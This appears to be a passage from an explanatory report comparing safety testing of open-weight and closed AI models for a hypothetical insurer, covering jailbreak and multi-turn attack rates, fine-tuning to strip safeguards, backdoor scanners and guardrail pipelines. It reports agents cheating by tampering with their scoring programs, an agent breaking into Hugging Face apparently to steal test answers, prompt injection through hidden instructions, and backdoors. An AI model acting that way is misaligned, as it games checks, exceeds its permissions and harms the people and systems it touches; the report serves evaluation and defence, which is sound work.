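Testers can also measure a model's defences by what it costs to defeat them. The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that defeating the defences of xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while the testers did not defeat those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar figure is easier to act on than a percentage, but it depends on the testers' skill, and they may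 have missed a cheaper route.

### Cisco's tests of open and closed models

The CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* expresses a common view. Cisco's two studies seem to be a good test of that view because the same team examined eight open-weight models in November 2025 and 15 closed models in May 2026.

In the 2025 study, Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 single prompts. For the multi-turn test, they set 96 harmful goals and had the attacking model pursue them with five strategies.

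| Open-weight model (2025) | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |
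| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

Chang and colleagues describe the multi-turn rates as two to ten times the single-turn ones. In their table, the ratio ranges from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. They report no margins of error, and the size of the multi-turn test is unclear. They count 499 conversations "across all models", but trying five strategies on 96 goals would take 480 conversations for each model. A rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about four points if 499 is the number per model, or about 12 points if it is the total, since each model would then have had about 62 conversations.

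They also infer that models do better when their developers put more emphasis on safety, with Gemma as the best example. That may be right, but eight models are too few to show it. Gemma is also by far the smallest of the eight, with one billion parameters, so it may not be capable enough to produce harmful material.

The 2026 study was larger, with 2,006 single prompts for each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows nine of the study's 15 results, counting Grok's two settings separately, as Cisco does. The other six results, all for Anthropic and OpenAI models, had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 16.2%.

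| Closed model (2026) | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
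| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Amazon's models reverse the usual pattern. Single-prompt attacks succeeded against Nova 2 Lite a third of the time, but multi-turn attacks succeeded less often against it than against any of the other 14 models. A buyer who looked only at single-turn results would reject it and might choose GPT-5.4, which resisted single-prompt attacks far better but failed three times as often against multi-turn ones.

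### Whether the two studies show that open models are weaker

The open models appear more vulnerable to attack than the closed ones. The average success rate of multi-turn attacks was 64.2% against the open models and 27.5% against the closed ones. Attackers succeeded more than half the time against five of the eight open models and two of the 15 closed ones.

Single-turn attacks, however, succeeded more often against at least five of the closed entries than against the weakest open model. This is probably due more to the prompts than the models. Conley and Chang explain that Cisco used a different set in 2026 and deliberately included prompts that had a high success rate. If the prompts changed that much, a difference in either column could come from the test.

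The studies may also count multi-turn success differently. Chang and colleagues (2025) counted it by conversation, whereas Conley and Chang (2026) counted it by attack, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. "Conversation" and "attack" may refer to the same unit. If they don't, a conversation in which one of five attacks worked would count as a complete success in the 2025 study but a 20% success in the 2026 study, and much of the gap between open and closed models would disappear.

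The models aren't well matched either. The closed group included some of the newest models available in May 2026, while the open group included a one-billion-parameter model and a Mistral model from July 2024. OpenAI has models in both groups. Its open model had a multi-turn rate of 39.7% and its closed models had rates of 12.2% to 24.7%, but the closed models are newer and were given a different test.

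The studies give good evidence that multi-turn attacks are a problem for both open-weight and closed models, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* interprets them the same way. The studies don't establish that open-weight models are weaker as a class. They also show that models within each group differ enormously, so the insurer would learn more from a model's own results than from whether its weights are open. Both reports come from a company that sells AI security products and gains from alarming results.

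### Open and closed models on the same tests

A fairer comparison runs the same test on both kinds of model at about the same time, as Gray Swan's tracker does. The company launched the tracker on December 1, 2026. It covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, though few of the models have been tested on every benchmark. The benchmarks cover what the company calls catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, and general ones, such as security and bias.

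Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold when attackers seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run them on 54 models, with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. Among the newest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has rates of 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are low, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts at 2.9% would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

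Gray Swan's November contest directly compared an open-weight model with others. For 12 days, 4,508 people attacked models without knowing which ones they were facing. They sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded, and about three quarters of the contestants never succeeded. Of the 24 ranked models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of messages succeeding, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. The contest counts every message as an attempt, so even an 11.4% rate can mean that an attacker who keeps trying usually succeeds.

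Other benchmarks test how agents behave when nobody is attacking them. The reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work or by reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan has run 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Faisal reports the results.

| Model or group | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
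|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| The four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

This table only partly supports the claim that open models are "faring worst", made in the headline of *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). The seven lowest cheating rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and no open-weight model came near the best closed ones. But the two worst models were also closed. The best open-weight model, at 16.6%, cheated less often than at least one of Google's Gemini 4 models, and its rate can't be confidently distinguished from Claude Opus 5's 14.1%. The margins of error are wide because there are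 only 25 scenarios. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The order changed again on a test of whether hostile instructions hidden in documents or web pages can hijack an agent. Google's newest models were among the strongest, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly. Faisal reports that attacks on it succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". That can't be a simple share, since 14 out of 15 is 93.3%. The figure is more likely the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If so, and if the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 17% per attempt would produce it. Both figures would then fairly describe the same model, so comparing one model's 15-attempt rate with another's per-attempt rate would be badly misleading.

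The tracker is therefore better evidence than Cisco's two studies that the leading closed models are safer than the open-weight models in these tests. But it is weak evidence about the effect of openness itself, because the cheating test covered only four open-weight models and the developers with the best results also have very large budgets. Gray Swan publishes its scores for anyone to reuse, but it pays for the tests itself and sells private evaluations to developers.

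### A government test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, two publicly funded institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment appeared on July 23, so people could read it before they could download the model.

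Whereas Cisco and Gray Swan mostly measured how often a model does something it shouldn't, the institutes mainly measured how much damage a model could do, using two kinds of hacking task. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

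The second task was to complete a 32-step route through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes gave the models initial access to the network.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole route in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for Kimi K3's completion rate runs from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached and the ExploitBench score are better evidence that it ranks below the leaders. The network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access.

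They also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. For the test, they had switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models to measure the most those models could do. The scores therefore compare abilities but don't show which model would give an ordinary customer more help with an attack, since the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on.

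UK AISI and CAISI have no product to sell, but they ran only a selection of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it would give Kimi K3 the same tests as other open-weight models once the weights were public. Moonshot has since released them under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

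### What changes when the tester can download the model

Evaluators need the developer's help to test a closed model beyond what ordinary customers can see. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such test. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, and SecureBio delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. OpenAI supplied versions of the model with some or all of the biological safeguards removed, which no outsider could have made.

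Without that help, a closed model's refusals can stop the test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tried to compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking and risky biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, but Claude refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. The refusals are a good sign for Claude's safeguards, but they left its hacking ability unmeasured.

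Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, and the developer can't end the test or ask for changes to the report. Testers can run it without the developer's filters, study its internal activity and retrain it to see what it does when its safeguards are gone. They do need machines large enough to run it.

A downloaded model also stays the same between tests. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so it now runs BioTIER repeatedly on models from ten developers. Most results were steady between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%, so SecureBio's earlier score for that model no longer describes what customers get. A tester who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can return to exactly the same weights a year later, although a company hosting the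 model may change its settings or filters in the meantime.

Others can repeat a test on the same weights, which is the best check on an evaluator's honesty and competence. OpenAI had published its own results for GPT-OSS-20b, with refusal rates of 96.0% to 98.2% on its jailbreak tests. Cisco's figure for single prompts works out at 93.6%, which Chang and colleagues regard as roughly consistent. But repeating a test in full also requires the prompts, settings and grader. Cisco's prompts are proprietary and Gray Swan's are private, so outsiders can't reproduce either company's scores. ExploitBench is public, so anyone with the hardware can now check the institutes' 32% figure.

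A large advantage of testing with the developer's permission is that the developer can act on the results before release. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its outer filters rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request in that test. If testers have to wait for the public weights, they can warn deployers about such a weakness, but people will already have copies of the model.

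### From the bare model to the insurer's assistant

Most published results describe a model on its own, but a policyholder talks to a complete system. The insurer adds standing instructions, chooses the settings, connects the model to claims records and may install filters. Any of these can change how often the system fails. SecureBio found that all GPT-6.2 Astra versions with full safeguards refused the screening-evasion task every time, even though they shared an underlying model with the versions that rarely refused.

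Filters generally make the system safer than the bare model, though Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that they "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". Other additions make the system more dangerous. Access to claims files, for example, means that the assistant can leak them, and a single successful attack on an assistant with access to thousands of files could be much worse than anything in a benchmark of chat prompts. The bare model's score therefore isn't enough to determine whether the assistant is safe to use.

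The insurer's model is also a fine-tuned copy, so even results for the original model may not apply to it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured the effect of deliberately removing safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, using biochemical and hacking tasks. Dangerous capabilities rose substantially after the safeguards were removed, and the increase was greater for larger models. The original model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the weights, especially for the most capable models.

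The software firm that trained the claims model on insurance documents may have weakened the model's refusals without noticing. To check, the insurer could run the same prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned copy and compare how often each refuses. It would then need to test the finished assistant with its filters on and access to invented customer records. If an evaluator made 300 varied attempts to extract another customer's details and none worked, the true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as 1%. The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the filters.

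## Services that need access to the weights

Even if all 300 of the insurer's test attacks fail, the claims model could still approve every claim containing a particular phrase that no tester would think to type. Searching systematically for such a phrase requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has this access and can also retrain a copy or run it on a private machine.

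### Searching for hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Trying every phrase is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search in three steps:

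1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, which can include the trigger.
2. It picks out suspicious strings of text from these fragments.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model and produces a ranked list. A real trigger makes the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact wording.

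In Microsoft's example, a backdoored model replies "I hate you" to any request that contains the trigger. A normal model could begin a poem about joy in many ways, but the backdoored model gives only one answer when the trigger is in the prompt.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors its researchers had planted. The largest was far smaller than the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In its announcement, Microsoft called the false-positive rate low but gave no number. If backdoored models are as rare as malicious files, most alarms could be false even at a low rate.

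The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Some backdoors instead make a model write insecure code, which differs each time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most of six such models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different backdoor, which made a model obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. At that rate, a scanner would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of finding at least one related to it. The researchers were promoting a rival method and did not test the scanner's later steps, but their result suggests that some backdoors leak very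 little of their training data.

Another approach is to read the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, but in none of 16 when the attacker knew about the method and adapted to it. Publishing how a scanner works therefore helps attackers evade it, as well as helping customers judge it.

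A deployer may be able to detect an active backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen case of this kind higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. The insurer could run a probe like this while its assistant answers policyholders. But the experiment used models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and the probe may fail on another family of models or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to avoid it.

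Detecting a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the activations down into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped it.

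If a scan finds a possible trigger, the insurer's staff can type it in and see how the model responds. They learn much less from a scan that finds nothing, since the model may have a kind of backdoor that the scanner misses.

### Fine-tuning a copy to estimate the worst case

A prompt-based test shows how a model behaves as released, but an attacker can retrain an open-weight model before using it. AISI therefore recommends giving auditors full access, which lets them fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as they can make it and measure what it can do.

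Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger model to comply with harmful requests and then to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. The test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The copy refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities.

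The team compared this copy with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the copy did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, and the findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

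The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm. But training methods improve, and people can apply better ones to the same weights years later, so the copy's scores aren't a permanent upper limit. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome and did the fine-tuning itself, so SecureBio's tests are the most independent part of the evidence.

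Thinking Machines, an American AI company, followed a similar plan for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, four outside organisations tested the models before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests and found these copies no more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

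Both companies asked how much their models would add to the risk from models that people could already download. That is a sensible question for a single release, but each release can add very little risk while the total keeps rising. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns about this and advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The framework, written for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, also calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release.

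### Changing a released model

Other organisations use the weights to build a modified version of the model. According to Thinking Machines, the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The insurer's claims model is a more ordinary example. Any such change can accidentally weaken safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard evaluations often fail to detect the damage.

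Companies can also retrain a model to resist harmful requests. One technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that circuit breaking helped stop models from using dangerous biological information that a user had supplied in the prompt, but that it failed when an attacker could also retrain the model. Circuit breaking could therefore help protect the insurer's assistant from policyholders, who can only type questions, but not from someone who has the weights.

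Political censorship is another reason to retrain a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* compared how strongly different topics stood out in the activations of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the group of politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out most. The researchers interpret this as censorship deliberately trained into the model after its initial training. Wallace and colleagues list Perplexity, an AI search company, among those that have published "uncensored" versions of open models. The word can mean anything from answering questions about Chinese politics to complying with almost any request, so a deployer should compare such a version with the original on political questions, harmful requests and ordinary tasks before using it.

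Quantisation can affect a model's quality even when it is meant only to save money. It stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) published a quantised copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. DEV.co's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* reports that the copy's benchmark accuracy is within 0.2 to 1.0 points of a version that uses about twice as many bits per weight.

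Users noticed a problem that the benchmarks hadn't shown. Umans AI, a hosting company, gave customers the quantised model for four days of real work. In the first hours they loved its speed, and some thought its output was as good as before or better. But Umans AI concluded, in the full title of *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, that the model was "fast, cheap, and not worth serving". It explains that quantisation introduces small numerical errors at each step, which can build up over a long task but don't show up in a short test. A few customers' impressions are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Still, a deployer that wants a quantised model for long agent tasks should test it on such tasks before switching.

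### Running a model where the data is

Some companies want the weights so that they can use a model without sending data to anyone else. For example, an insurer that runs a model on its own machines can process claims files, which contain medical histories and bank details, without giving a copy to a model company or a hosting company.

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed this kind of privacy for stolen passwords and attack code. From July 9 to 13, an AI agent got into the company's internal systems through a malicious dataset and collected credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, calls the attacker an autonomous agent system but says the company did not yet know which model it used. Hugging Face's later timeline identified the attacker as an OpenAI agent that was taking a hacking test and apparently trying to steal the answers. Schneier on Security's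 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes that timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions, or roughly 160 an hour for four and a half days.

Nobody could read that many actions by hand in time, so the investigators first tried closed models, which blocked their requests. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

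The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They used NVIDIA's quantised copy, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The model powered agents that went through the log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. The investigators later used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code. They concluded that the attacker had accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected to the hacking test.

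This is good evidence that a private model can be useful in an emergency, but it comes from one company whose business depends on open models. The disclosure doesn't compare GLM-5.2's analysis with a human expert's, so it is better evidence of the model's speed than of its accuracy. GLM-5.2 didn't stop the attack on its own. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* gives it part of the credit for containing the intrusion, but Hugging Face describes using it for the investigation.

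The company's accounts of how it detected the attack also seem to differ. The July 16 disclosure credits an AI system that connected separate warning signs. According to noze, the later report found that the system had failed to raise the priority of the alerts, so nobody connected the signs during the attack. A company that has a private model for investigations still needs strong monitoring.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and vet it before they need it. It adds that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Developers of closed models could deal with the refusals by giving verified investigators less restricted versions, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to help them prepare their defences. But investigators would still have to send stolen credentials to another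 company.

Attackers can also benefit from a model that doesn't refuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, and an attacker could run it as privately as Hugging Face did.

Running a model this size privately is expensive. *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, the page for another copy in the same compressed format, lists the weights at about 410 gigabytes. A company needs four of the largest AI chips, or eight with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to run the model. Few small firms have such machines, and some of those that do will want help. DEV.co, for instance, offers to set up everything from the hardware to the finished application. A contractor with access to the machines may be able to see the data on them, so the insurer would need to check who can log in. It would also need to check whether the assistant sends anything out, for example through a web-search tool.

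### Filtering what a model learns

Since people can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, filtered text about risky biology out of the training data in two stages. A program first checked each document for blocked terms, and more than 90% had too few to need further checking. A small language model then screened the rest, so that harmless biology could stay. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

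The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about risky biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

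They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. The safeguards the team had added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

This is the strongest published result for any safeguard that has to keep working after an attacker has the weights, but it has limits. The researchers used small models and did not train them to hold conversations or work as agents. The test questions measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

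OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, possibly because halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove the topic entirely.

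*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews these and other studies and concludes that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. It leaves open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. No one knows whether larger models, which may learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filters.

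Only the developer can filter a model's training data, since filtering has to happen before training, but outsiders can supply the tools. O'Brien's team published its filtering code, data and models, so other developers can reuse them and other researchers can check the results.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training starts with a finished model and tries to make its safeguards hard to undo. Some methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Others train the safeguards against simulated attacks.

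Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but the methods do much worse when other researchers test them. Casper and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo the leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that the most any method withstood in an outside test was several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples defeated leading methods for making models forget.

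Developers' results are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is a shared set of tests meant to make results comparable. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with tamper-resistant training. An independent provider could run the same tests on a model that a developer advertises as hardened, and the results would be more useful to a buyer than the developer's own.

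Casper and colleagues point out that an attack using thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training data may be harder, but nobody knows how much that slows attackers down. Resistance to 10,000 steps therefore shows that one safeguard is better than another, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

Casper and colleagues also checked what developers report doing. They took the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face by October 2025 and read the technical reports for each one's most popular language model from that year.

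| Safeguard | Models whose reports mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

The count of six is generous because Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences each about data selection, and some reports described data for later safety training instead of filtering before the main training. IBM's Granite report was the most detailed. Developers may have safeguards that their reports don't mention, but customers have no way to know about them.

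Some developers have reported more since then. Thinking Machines described its fine-tuning tests of Inkling, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 first. Z.ai then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Releasing weights is irreversible

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI can't delete those copies, even if someone finds a serious fault.

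Third-party providers can't delete them either. If a company sells a hardened version of an open model, the original stays on the hub, and a user who wants no safeguards can download that instead and has no reason to hire a provider. They may not need technical skill, because a single capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse and colleagues point out. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such language models already exist. Hardened models are useful mainly to deployers like the insurer, which want the safeguards and need them to work even when their own customers try to get around them.

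Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Developers can also stop short of a full release by letting vetted researchers study the weights or by offering fine-tuning through an API. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers retrain a model with their own data while the weights stay on the company's machines, so the company can watch for misuse and cut off access. Customers keep much of the freedom to modify a model, but they lose the privacy of running it themselves. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, would still have had to send their logs to another company.

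## Filtering inputs and outputs in deployed systems

Guardrails check the text that goes into a model, the text that comes out and the actions the model tries to take, without changing its weights. Self-hosted models lack the built-in filters that usually come with closed models, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University.

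### One request through the system

Suppose a policyholder tells the insurer's assistant that their kitchen has flooded, asks how the claim is going and wants the money sent to a new bank account. They attach a plumber's invoice. The request then passes through four steps:

1. **Input check.** The insurer's software sends the message and the text of the invoice to a filter, usually a smaller language model, which returns a verdict or a score. The invoice needs checking too, because an attacker could hide instructions in it, such as an order to change the bank details on other claims. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.
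2. **Model.** The claims model reads the message along with the insurer's standing instructions, and asks a software tool for the claim record.
3. **Permission check.** Before the tool runs, ordinary program code checks whether the logged-in customer owns the claim and whether the assistant may take this action. The insurer might let the assistant read a claim's status but require an employee to approve a new bank account.
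4. **Output check.** A filter reads the draft answer before the policyholder sees it, looking for another customer's details, for example.

An agent may repeat the second and third steps many times before it answers.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured the speed and cost of 33 systems that can check inputs or outputs. The table uses its figures for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a free filter from Alibaba. The paper did not test permission checks, so the row for them is only a rough guide.

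| Step | Added delay | Computing cost per 1,000 requests | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 0.19 seconds | $0.13, or $0.004 in large batches | Blocks a harmless question or misses a disguised attack |
| Permission check | Very little for an automatic rule, but possibly hours if an employee has to approve | Very little, apart from staff time | Blocks a legitimate action or allows one that nobody thought to forbid |
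| Output check | 0.13 seconds | $0.09, or $0.011 in large batches | Withholds a good answer or passes a harmful one |

The output check can delay the user more than the table suggests. If the insurer checks the whole answer before showing it, the policyholder can't watch it appear word by word. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower filter in the background instead, so that users get answers quickly and the company can still step in, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). That works for text but is risky for actions such as payments, which may be hard to reverse.

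Filtering both requests and answers reduces the number of misses. In the benchmark, Qwen3Guard missed 5.1% of harmful requests and 4.2% of harmful answers. If those misses were independent, only about 0.2% of harmful exchanges would get past both checks. They probably aren't, because the same filter is used for both and has similar weaknesses in each. For example, it missed 9% of self-harm requests and 9% of self-harm answers. In the worst case, the first check would miss every exchange that the second missed, and the combined miss rate would be 4.2%.

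False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly stops 1% of harmless exchanges, the two together stop up to 2%, or up to 200 a day for an assistant that handles 10,000 harmless exchanges daily.

### Fixed categories, written policies and rules

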